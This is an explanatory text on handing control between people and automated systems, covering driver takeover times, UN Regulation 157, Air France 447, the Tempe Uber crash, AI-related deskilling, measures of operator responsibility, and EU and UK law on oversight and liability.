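6. Both parties confirm who is now in control.

Handing control back is safe only if the person can take over in less time than is available. In research on automated driving, the time budget is the time from the alert to the system's limit. Takeover time is the time from the alert to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, call the difference between the two the takeover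 buffer.

A positive buffer can still be too short, because takeover time does not include the time needed to complete the action. Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h alerts its driver 7 seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle. The vehicle is 233 metres away, and hard braking at 8 m/s² takes 69 metres. The driver therefore has to start braking within 4.9 seconds of the alert to avoid a collision.

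### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average of the 520 mean takeover times was 2.72 seconds, but the means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some of the largest differences came from experiments that changed one condition at a time:

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
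|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed before the alert | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Looking at a fixed screen | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Sound instead of a visual alert alone | 1.41 seconds shorter |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 second shorter |

The results for closed eyes and sound each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers react more slowly but are more cautious and start earlier.

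Drivers also take over faster in urgent situations. Across the studies, mean takeover times averaged 3.95 seconds when urgency was low and 2.25 seconds when it was high. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to drivers using the extra time to check their mirrors and adjust their position. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of danger, and some studies found that hurried drivers braked or steered too sharply.

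More recent experiments show the same pattern. Liang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu, Yao and colleagues that tested four time budgets at 60 km/h:

| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 2.07 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 2.98 seconds | 4.02 seconds |
| 11 seconds | 3.47 seconds | 7.53 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 3.08 seconds | 11.92 seconds |

Most of the extra time went into the buffer. Wu and colleagues recommended 15 seconds, while other researchers have recommended as little as 5. The most common time budget in experiments is 7 seconds, but the 2013 study that made it popular found that drivers given only 7 seconds understood the situation poorly. If the budget is very long, drivers may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it.

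A time budget based on the mean takeover time is too short for slower drivers. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers who were talking on the phone in dense traffic had a 7-second budget at 120 km/h. They took 3.66 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. Takeover times are typically skewed, with a few responses much slower than the rest. If these followed a lognormal distribution, a common choice for such data, about 2% of drivers would take longer than 7 seconds. About 14% would take longer than 4.9 seconds, which is too late to stop for the vehicle in the earlier example, though some of them could still steer around it if the next lane were free.

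The pooled data are of little use for the rarest and most dangerous cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget. The studies usually left out drivers who did not respond, and nearly all the studies used simulators. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, the average time was only 1.14 seconds. But manufacturers employ test drivers to watch the road, so this figure is a poor guide to how quickly someone who is reading would take over.

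### UN Regulation No. 157

One way to deal with drivers who are slow to take back control is to make the car safe even if they never respond. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) takes this approach to automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed without further input from the driver. These systems may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Their maximum permitted speed was 60 km/h when the regulation took effect in 2021 and has been 130 km/h since January 2023.

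When the driver needs to take back control, the system issues a transition demand, a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and keeps driving in the meantime. It must also shut off any film or other entertainment on the car's own screens. Within four seconds, the warning must become stronger and include a vibration or similar physical signal, unless the car is standing still.

If the driver still does not respond, the system carries out a minimum-risk manoeuvre. This may start no earlier than ten seconds after the demand, except after a severe failure, when it may start at once. The car switches on its hazard lights, slows down at no more than 4 m/s² in normal circumstances, and stops in the safest place it can reach. Systems that drive faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there.

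When the system knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it has to issue the demand to take over early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². If it keeps its speed for ten seconds after the demand and then brakes, the demand must begin at least 524 metres before the exit, and the car will stop about 19 seconds after the demand begins.

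When the system detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must immediately demand that the driver take over. It must also be able to stop behind a stationary obstacle by itself, so the driver's takeover time affects how smooth the transfer is more than whether the car crashes. Severe failures are the exception, because the system may no longer meet the regulation's requirements.

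While the system drives, the regulation also requires it to check that the driver is available, based on at least two signs from the past 30 seconds, such as blinking and deliberate head movements. If it cannot find them, it warns the driver and issues a transition demand no more than 15 seconds later. The system therefore asks a sleeping driver to take over even if nothing on the road requires it.

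The driver completes a transfer by holding the steering wheel and either overriding the system or looking at the road or the mirrors. A driver who grabs the wheel while still looking at a phone, without overriding the system, does not yet have control. Once the system is off, the car must not switch automatically to another function that steers or controls the speed. This prevents the driver from mistaking partial help for full automation.

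The regulation has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records. The four-second and ten-second limits come from the version that took effect in January 2023, and UN members have since adopted several supplements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Supplement 3 to the 01 series of amendments* (2024) concerns electromagnetic interference, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) mainly restricts lane changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), scheduled for a vote in June 2026, would exempt lane keeping systems approved under the UN's broader regulation on automated driving systems.

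### The out-of-the-loop problem

A driver who has looked away for ten minutes mainly needs to look at the road again, but operators who have supervised a machine for years may also have lost some of the understanding and skill they need to take over from it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge described how operators who only monitor a machine no longer practise the work they must take over when it fails. Something has usually gone wrong by the time they take over, so they need more skill than usual. Automation therefore increases the need for training. Nylin and colleagues cite reviews from 2012 and 2018 that found these problems largely unsolved, although the 2018 review also noted that aviation had become safer as people learned to deal with them.

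Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested how well people take over after automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions for a car trip using an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, set to different levels of automation. After the system failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. They had seen the relevant information but understood less well what it meant for their goal. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was probably that people had gone from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

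*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pools 18 experiments to compare how automation affects performance in routine operation and when it fails. As the degree of automation rose, people and machines performed better together in routine operation, and workload tended to fall. When the automation failed, however, performance and situation awareness were worse. These losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions.

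Whether more automation is worthwhile depends on how often it fails. Suppose it lowers the error rate in routine cases from 1% to 0.2% but raises the operator's error rate after a failure from 10% to 40%. Total errors fall only if the automation fails in fewer than about 2.6% of cases. If an error after a failure does 100 times as much harm as a routine one, total harm falls only if the automation fails in fewer than about 1 in 3,750 cases.

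The pooled results rank experiments by statistical significance, so they show the direction of the effects better than their size. Jamieson and Skraaning, whom Nylin and colleagues cite, argue that the degree of automation is a poor predictor of workload in complex workplaces. Designers should therefore test the step from analysis to action in a simulator with trained operators.

### Air France 447

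On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, cruising at 35,000 feet, when ice blocked its speed sensors. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The times below come from the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation office.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
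| 0 seconds | The autopilot disconnects, and one co-pilot announces almost at once that he has the controls |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot remarks that they have lost the speed readings |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously, and goes on for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea |

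This was an excellent takeover by the measure that driving researchers use. The alert was immediate, the pilot responded within seconds, and both co-pilots knew who was flying. But between the alert and the response, the crew failed to work out what was happening. The pilot raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. All 228 people on board died. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they were in a stall and so never tried to recover.

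The pilots had plenty of time at first. The aircraft was in steady, level flight, and at least some of the speed readings returned within a minute. If the pilots had held the nose and engine power roughly where they were, the aircraft would probably have kept flying. Instead, the pilot's inputs used up that time within a minute. The time available is therefore not fixed at the moment of the alert, and designers should consider what a startled person is likely to do in that time.

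The aircraft also gave the crew confusing information. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to treat the angle-of-attack readings as valid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the correct response, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted.

Loss of practice probably contributed to the crash, but one accident is not enough to tell how much. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings at that height. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so automation alone does not explain the crash.

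### Loss of skill with AI

The best-known evidence that working with AI can erode expert skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared adenoma detection rates at four Polish centres for the three months before and the three months after the centres began using an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

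| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the AI, with its help | 734 | 25.3% |

When the doctors worked without the AI, their detection rate was 6 percentage points lower than before the AI was introduced (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

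The study was observational rather than randomized, however, so the patients whom doctors examined without the AI may have had fewer adenomas. The number of colonoscopies also rose 74% at the same time, from 795 to 1,382, and other researchers replied that the heavier workload could have lowered detection by making doctors hurry. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention when the AI was off, which would reduce detection just as much but be easier to reverse.

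The rate for AI-assisted colonoscopies was about 3 points higher than the unaided rate in the same months, but still below the rate before the AI was introduced. Lost skill, a heavier workload or a change in patients could each explain this. A stronger study would introduce the AI at different centres in random order and regularly test the doctors without it.

Evidence from other fields is mixed on how well people work without AI after using it. *The generative paradox* (Trifonov and Levit, 2026) cites four experiments with 3,562 participants in which generative AI improved people's immediate work, but the gains did not consistently last when they worked alone. In a field experiment in mathematics, students with unrestricted access to AI did worse without it afterwards, while a version with safeguards designed with teachers largely avoided the loss. A carefully designed AI tutor in physics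 produced large learning gains. These studies concern learners, who may fail to acquire a skill, rather than experts, who may lose one.

Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

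### Testing the remedies

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. The earlier experiment, in which people detected more engine faults after briefly monitoring the engines themselves, supports the idea that this helps operators stay attentive. Whether it preserves their skill is less certain. After the Polish doctors began using AI, they still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more manual work than most control rooms could schedule. If the drop in detection came from a loss of skill, that much practice did not prevent it.

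Manual work also leads to more errors when the machine is better than the person. Suppose an AI makes one error in 1,000 cases and a person one in 100. If the person does 5% of the cases by hand, the overall error rate rises by nearly half, from 0.1% to 0.145%. Designers can limit the harm by choosing cases in which mistakes are easy to correct, or by having the AI check the person's work. Casner's results suggest that people should practice diagnosis and planning as well as handling the controls. Trifonov and Levit go further and propose that designers consider how much skill people will retain, as well as current performance, when they divide tasks between people and machines. Their argument is about education, but it applies equally to an operator who has to be the backup.

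Withdrawing automation gradually gives the person time to adjust. UN Regulation No. 157 allows this on a small scale by letting corrective steering fade out after the driver takes over. Nylin and colleagues propose that the automation consult the person before it gives up any control. In their example, an automated air traffic system plans to turn an aircraft close to the border of the neighbouring sector, but has no authority to arrange this with the controller there. It asks its own controller to decide while the turn would still work, and times the question to fit what the controller is doing. They developed the idea on a single scripted scenario, so there is no evidence from this work that controllers respond better.

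Gradual withdrawal works only while the automation can still do part of the job, as it can when a car nears a motorway exit or bad weather. When the airspeed sensors on Air France 447 iced over, the autopilot lost data it needed and could not have withdrawn gradually over two minutes. Designers could still leave a simpler function running in such a case, such as one that holds the aircraft's attitude without using its speed.

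Simulator practice can prepare people for these sudden cases. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were a second faster the second time they took over, but the repeat usually followed soon after the first attempt, so the result gives little evidence of how long the benefit lasts. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) found in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* that 18 airline pilots handled familiar emergencies well when they occurred as in training, but much less consistently when they occurred unexpectedly. Instructors should therefore vary the timing and circumstances, although, as Bainbridge pointed out, they cannot rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of.

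Displays that show how close the machine is to its limits have some of the best experimental support. In *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible* (2007), Seppelt and Lee gave some drivers in a simulator a continuous display of how well the cruise control was handling the car ahead. In traffic, these drivers switched the system off before it reached its limits more often than drivers without the display. When the car needed more braking than the system could supply, they braked faster and more consistently, and none of them crashed. The display in effect gave drivers more time to take over, because they began to regain awareness before any alert.

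This kind of display needs a limit that the machine can measure. Cruise control has a known maximum braking force, and the BEA recommended that regulators consider giving pilots a direct reading of the angle of attack, which shows how close the wings are to stalling. An AI that recognises images has no such fixed limit. It could display its confidence, but that can mislead on unfamiliar inputs, so the person might see no reason to prepare to take over.

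## Who answers for the outcome

A driver who takes control from an automated system two seconds before a crash may be held responsible for all of it. Whether that is fair depends on what the driver could do in two seconds, what the driver had the authority to do earlier, and who decided how much time the driver would have. Responsibility can be legal (paying damages or facing prosecution), moral (deserving blame), or organisational (accounting to an employer or regulator). Someone can bear one kind without the others. For example, a plant's owner may owe damages for an accident that nobody deserves blame for.

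### Keeping responsibility within ability and authority

A scheme from research on highly automated cars compares four things for each party:

- Ability is the skill and the means to perform a function, including enough time.
- Authority is what the party has the right to do.
- Control is the influence the party actually has on events.
- Responsibility is the duty that designers, employers or the law assign beforehand, and that others judge afterwards.

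Under this scheme, a party should have authority only over what it can do, and responsibility only for what it has both the ability and the authority to do. After an accident, those who had more control should answer for more of it. A machine cannot answer for anything, so its share passes to people such as its developers and owner.

A parent crossing a busy road with a small child follows these rules. The child is worse at judging traffic, so the parent decides when to cross and answers if something goes wrong. In automated systems, the person who answers may lack any of the other three:

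| The person answers but lacks | Example |
|---|---|
| Authority | An operator must keep a process within limits but may not change the controller's settings |
| Ability | The crew of the Lion Air 737 MAX that crashed in 2018 could cut power to the stabiliser, but nobody had told them about MCAS |
| Control | An operator approves an AI's recommendations without any other source of information |

Ability can change within seconds, while authority and responsibility usually stay where designers or lawmakers put them. In HAVEit, a European project that built such cars around 2010, the most automated mode became unavailable when a sensor degraded. The car could brake by itself in an emergency too sudden for the driver to handle, but the driver could still override it. The designers knew this broke their own rule, but traffic law required that drivers always be able to override the car.

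The parties also need to agree on who is in control. If the driver thinks the car is steering but the car's software has handed steering back, nobody is steering, and afterwards each side can blame the other.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

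| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Its classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | It recognises an emergency and holds back from braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
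| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the car begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not tell that she was crossing. It also could not anticipate that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross. Uber had added the one-second pause because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the system did not alert her when the pause began.

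The investigators calculated that an operator who was watching the road would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and respond, and concluded that she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The operator had the authority to act and, if she had been watching, probably the ability. But she would have had to notice the danger before the system identified it. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late for most people, since the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' pooled studies was 2.72 seconds.

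Uber had also removed other safeguards:

- It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to avoid radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that these might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity.
- About five months earlier, it had gone from two people in each car to one, which let it run more cars.
- It had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the video. It had still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in under a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings.

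The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign fault, and US law bars its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

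Criminal law treated the operator and the company differently. In 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on terms it did not disclose.

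Marc Green objects to the NTSB's ranking of causes. He argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the operator was bound to lose vigilance after the car had completed the test route 72 times without trouble. He thinks the word "complacency" blames the operator's state of mind for a lapse that the design of the job produced. The monitoring experiments described earlier partly support him, because people who supervise reliable automation do miss its failures. They do not excuse streaming a television show, which was a choice and broke a company rule. But the same experiments gave Uber reason to expect that some operators would stop watching, and the 18 cases showed that some already had.

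### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gave a name to such operators when they take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over its behaviour. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator, according to EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers that hosted a session by Elish. According to an *Observer* column republished on Memex, the Air France 447 pilots, the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the operator in Tempe were all in this position.

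The Tempe operator was only partly a crumple zone. She had far more control than the 737 MAX crews had over MCAS, and she could have watched the road. But she alone faced prosecution for a death to which her employer's decisions had also contributed.

### The responsibility gap and meaningful human control

In a moral crumple zone, the wrong person takes the blame. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described the opposite problem, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can know and control what it does, but a machine that keeps learning in use may act in ways neither could have predicted. Matthias argued that society must then either stop using such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

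Critics can reply that people are responsible for more than the behaviour they foresee. A company that releases a system it cannot predict has chosen that risk and can answer for it. The Tempe crash supports this reply. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of wrong classifications, but pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks were a known hazard. Uber trained its operators for it, the operators met it routinely, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Failing to plan for it was an ordinary human decision. A responsibility gap is more plausible when a carefully tested and supervised system causes a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect.

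Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 to prevent such gaps by design. They hold that people have meaningful human control over a system if it meets two conditions:

- Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing means that its actions lead back to at least one person, in design or in use, who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

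Neither condition requires a person to operate the controls, so an automatic emergency brake could satisfy both while the driver does nothing. A system could also fail both even though a person presses "approve" every few seconds. Uber's system failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to a person in the road as a reason to brake. The tracing condition is easier to satisfy in this case because Uber's engineers and managers had chosen to include the braking pause and to use a single operator.

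The conditions are hard to turn into a test. Designers would have to say which reasons count, and a system can track those reasons in most situations but fail in a rare one. The tracing condition can also be too easy to meet, because some manager has signed off on almost every system. Neither condition quantifies how much a particular operator contributes.

### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed such a number. It measures causal responsibility, a person's actual contribution to outcomes, and uses entropy, the measure of uncertainty from information theory. If an outcome x occurs with probability p(x), then:

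**H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)**

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Let Z be the action the whole system takes, Y₁ to Yₘ the machine's measurements, Yₐ its analysis and Yₛ the action it selects. The person's share is the part of the uncertainty about Z that remains once we know everything the machine did:

**Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)**

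If a machine only recommends one of two actions (Y) and the person makes the final choice (X), this becomes:

**Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)**

Suppose an AI reviews 100 cases and recommends stopping a pump in 50 of them and leaving it on in the other 50. The operator follows the advice in 45 cases of each kind. The operator stops the pump 50 times in all, so H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit. The four combinations of recommendation and action have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, which gives H(X, Y) = 1.47 bits. The operator's share is therefore (1.47 − 1) / 1, or 47%.

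With the same even split of recommendations, the share depends only on how often the operator overrules the AI:

| Operator overrules the AI | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| 1 case in 2 | 100% |
| 1 case in 10 | 47% |
| 1 case in 100 | 8% |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 1% |

Douer and Meyer calculated the share of responsibility held by an ideally rational person who classifies targets with a machine's help. The share fell as the machine got better at telling targets from other objects and rose as the person got better. It dropped below 20% once the machine's sensitivity was more than twice the person's. A person who weighed false alarms and misses very differently from the machine's designers relied less on the machine, even when it was much better at detection. Their share could then rise from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

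If time is not a factor, the person's share of responsibility is the same whether the machine needs their approval or they only have a veto. Douer and Meyer conclude that policies of keeping a "human in the loop" can mislead, because they specify the person's role without ensuring that the person affects the outcome.

### Measured and felt responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did. Sixty students played factory quality inspectors. Each saw rectangles of different lengths and had to reject the defective ones, which tended to be longer. A red or green light showed a machine's verdict. Half the students had an easy version of the task, in which unaided judgement could be right about 87% of the time. The other half had a hard version, in which it could be right about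 69% of the time. Each student worked with one machine that was right 87% of the time and one that was right 69% of the time.

| Student's task | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The gap was largest among students with the hard task and the accurate machine. They contributed almost four times as much as they should have and did worse than if they had followed the light. A person's causal share can therefore be high because they made the result worse.

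After working with each machine, the students rated how much they had relied on it and how much it had contributed. These ratings of felt responsibility correlated strongly with the model's predictions, which suggests that people notice when a machine is doing most of the work. But the ratings were about contribution in a task worth a few points, so they do not show whether operators would feel less guilt after an injury.

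### Objections to the measure

The measure does not distinguish a useful contribution from a harmful one. An operator who overrules the AI in one case in ten scores 47%, whether the overrides are random or correct its mistakes. A supervisor can also substantially reduce failures and still score close to zero. The supervisor described earlier caught 90% of an AI's errors, wrongly overruled 0.05% of its correct outputs and cut the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.06%. If the AI's two possible outputs are equally common, this supervisor overrules 0.14% of them and scores about 1.5%.

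The human share is useful for identifying supervisors who have no influence, but it is a poor design target because designers could also raise it by installing a worse machine. In the table above, the accurate machine lowers the predicted share for the hard task from 69% to 12%.

This measure is also an average over many cases, so it cannot divide responsibility for one accident. Douer and Meyer describe an older measure for single events. Each party gets a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party's action. In Tempe, an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash with nothing else changed, so N is 0 and her score is 1. If Volvo's braking would have prevented it, Uber's decision to switch it off also scores 1. Two parties can therefore both be fully responsible under the older measure,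 which may be right, but the scores don't show how a court should split the damages.

Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model ignores time and assumes that people and machines do not change, so it does not cover operators who tire, learn or lose skill. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which demonstrates the model in use, calls the work a proof of concept and leaves more complex automation to later studies. Even a perfect measure would settle only the causal question, not who is to blame. A lifeguard who sleeps while a swimmer drowns has in one sense contributed nothing to the outcome, but is to blame because it was the lifeguard's job to intervene.

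### What the law requires now

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use these systems. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use and notify the provider if it poses a serious risk. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

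The required competence and authority correspond to ability and authority in the scheme above, so a deployer that left an untrained person in charge of a system would be breaking the law. But neither article sets a minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. An organisation could train its staff, give them a stop button and still have supervisors who rarely notice a mistake.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as safety components in the electricity supply, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The EU leaves such requirements for cars and aircraft mainly to separate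 legislation.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further for road vehicles by changing who is legally responsible for the driving. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers instead to the regulator, which can fine it or withdraw its authorisation. If the car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for running it. Victims claim from the vehicle's insurer under a 2018 Act, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

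The user-in-charge keeps some duties, such as insuring the car and responding to a request to take over. Once the time allowed for that transition has passed, they are legally the driver again. Their protection therefore depends on allowing enough time for drivers who respond slowly as well as for average ones.

The Act would probably not have protected the operator in Tempe. A vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if nobody has to watch it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Uber's prototype needed someone to do that, so the operator would have remained its driver in law. The British scheme does not recognise a middle position in which the car drives and a person answers for it, but people in test cars and cars with driver-assistance systems are still in that position and still liable.

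### Accountable pilots and strict liability

The European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations want accountability to match authority. On this view, a captain who answers for a flight needs real authority over the automation. It also follows that if designers let a machine overrule the crew, the crew should not answer for what the machine then does. Pilots have an obvious interest in this principle, since it protects their jobs and licences, but the scheme for automated cars reaches the same rule starting from design.

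Alignment is hard to apply after an accident with several causes. Investigators may take years to establish who had control at each moment, and meanwhile victims have to prove that somebody was careless. Strict liability avoids this because the liable party pays for the harm whether or not it was at fault. In 2020 the European Parliament recommended strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, meaning the businesses that run and benefit from them rather than the employees at the controls. A revised EU directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of carelessness, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims generally still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm.

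The economic argument for strict liability is that it gives the company that chooses the safeguards a reason to pay for them. Suppose a safeguard costs €5,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a €10 million accident by one in 1,000. It is worth buying because it prevents €10,000 of expected harm a year. If victims can prove fault in only one case in four, the company expects to save only €2,500 a year in damages, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. Under strict liability, the company expects to save the full €10,000.

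Strict liability can also discourage useful systems. If an automated car has half as many accidents as human drivers, but its maker must pay for all of the car's accidents while human drivers' insurance covers theirs, the maker may charge more or stay out of the market. Insurance reduces this problem, but it also weakens the incentive to prevent accidents unless premiums reflect each company's safety record. If a law made the individual operator strictly liable, operators would be legally responsible even for failures they could not prevent, which would make the moral crumple zone part of the law.

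The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the pilots are mainly concerned with blame, licences and prosecution, while strict liability concerns who pays. A law could make the airline or the manufacturer pay for any crash and hold the captain accountable only for decisions the captain had the ability and authority to make. Under a similar law, Uber would have had to pay for the Tempe crash regardless of what the operator was doing, which would have given the company a stronger reason to keep the second person in the car. The operator would still have been accountable for looking at her phone, which was the part she controlled.

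## Writing the division down and testing it

Designers write down the division of work so that others can review it, with one entry for each function in each state of the system. Each entry states who performs the function, who has authority over it, who supervises, what triggers a change, how long a transfer may take, what the fallback state is and who is accountable for the outcome. If they cannot fill in part of an entry, they still have a decision to make.

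### An AI assistant for overloaded power lines

A power line that carries too much current heats up and sags. If nobody relieves it, protective equipment disconnects it, and its power shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. Operators can relieve a line by switching substation equipment to reroute power, or by having power plants change their output.

AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic, is working on an assistant that recommends such actions to operators. RTE, the French grid operator, has run competitions in which AI agents control a simulated grid. In one 2021 competition, agents had to warn the human operator when they expected to lose control, and each warning used part of a limited budget for the operator's attention.

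The assistant and numbers in the table are invented. The assistant handles one function, relieving a line that can tolerate its overload for 20 minutes.

| | Normal | Operator busy | AI unreliable | Urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No other trigger applies | Three overloads waiting at once | Data missing, or a grid layout that engineers never tested | Five minutes until the line disconnects |
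| Performs | AI proposes, operator switches | AI switches, using a list of approved actions | Operator, with conventional software | Conventional controller lowers power-plant output |
| Has authority | Operator | AI within the list, unless the operator or shift supervisor vetoes within a minute | Operator | Controller |
| Supervises | Operator | Shift supervisor | Shift supervisor | Operator |
| Time allowed for transfer | Ten minutes of normal readings before the AI returns | One minute | 15 minutes | None |
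| Fallback state | Lower power-plant output | Lower power-plant output | Lower power-plant output | Line disconnected |
| Answers within the company | Operator for the choice | Managers who approved the list | Operator for the choice, managers for staffing | Engineers who maintain the controller |

The system checks for the urgent state first, then for an unreliable AI, then for a busy operator. When the operator is busy, managers are responsible for the AI's switching because one minute is too short for someone with three overloads to judge a proposal. The approved list should contain only actions that the operator can quickly reverse. Managers also need to review the list whenever a line is out for maintenance, since an action that normally relieves one line may then overload another.

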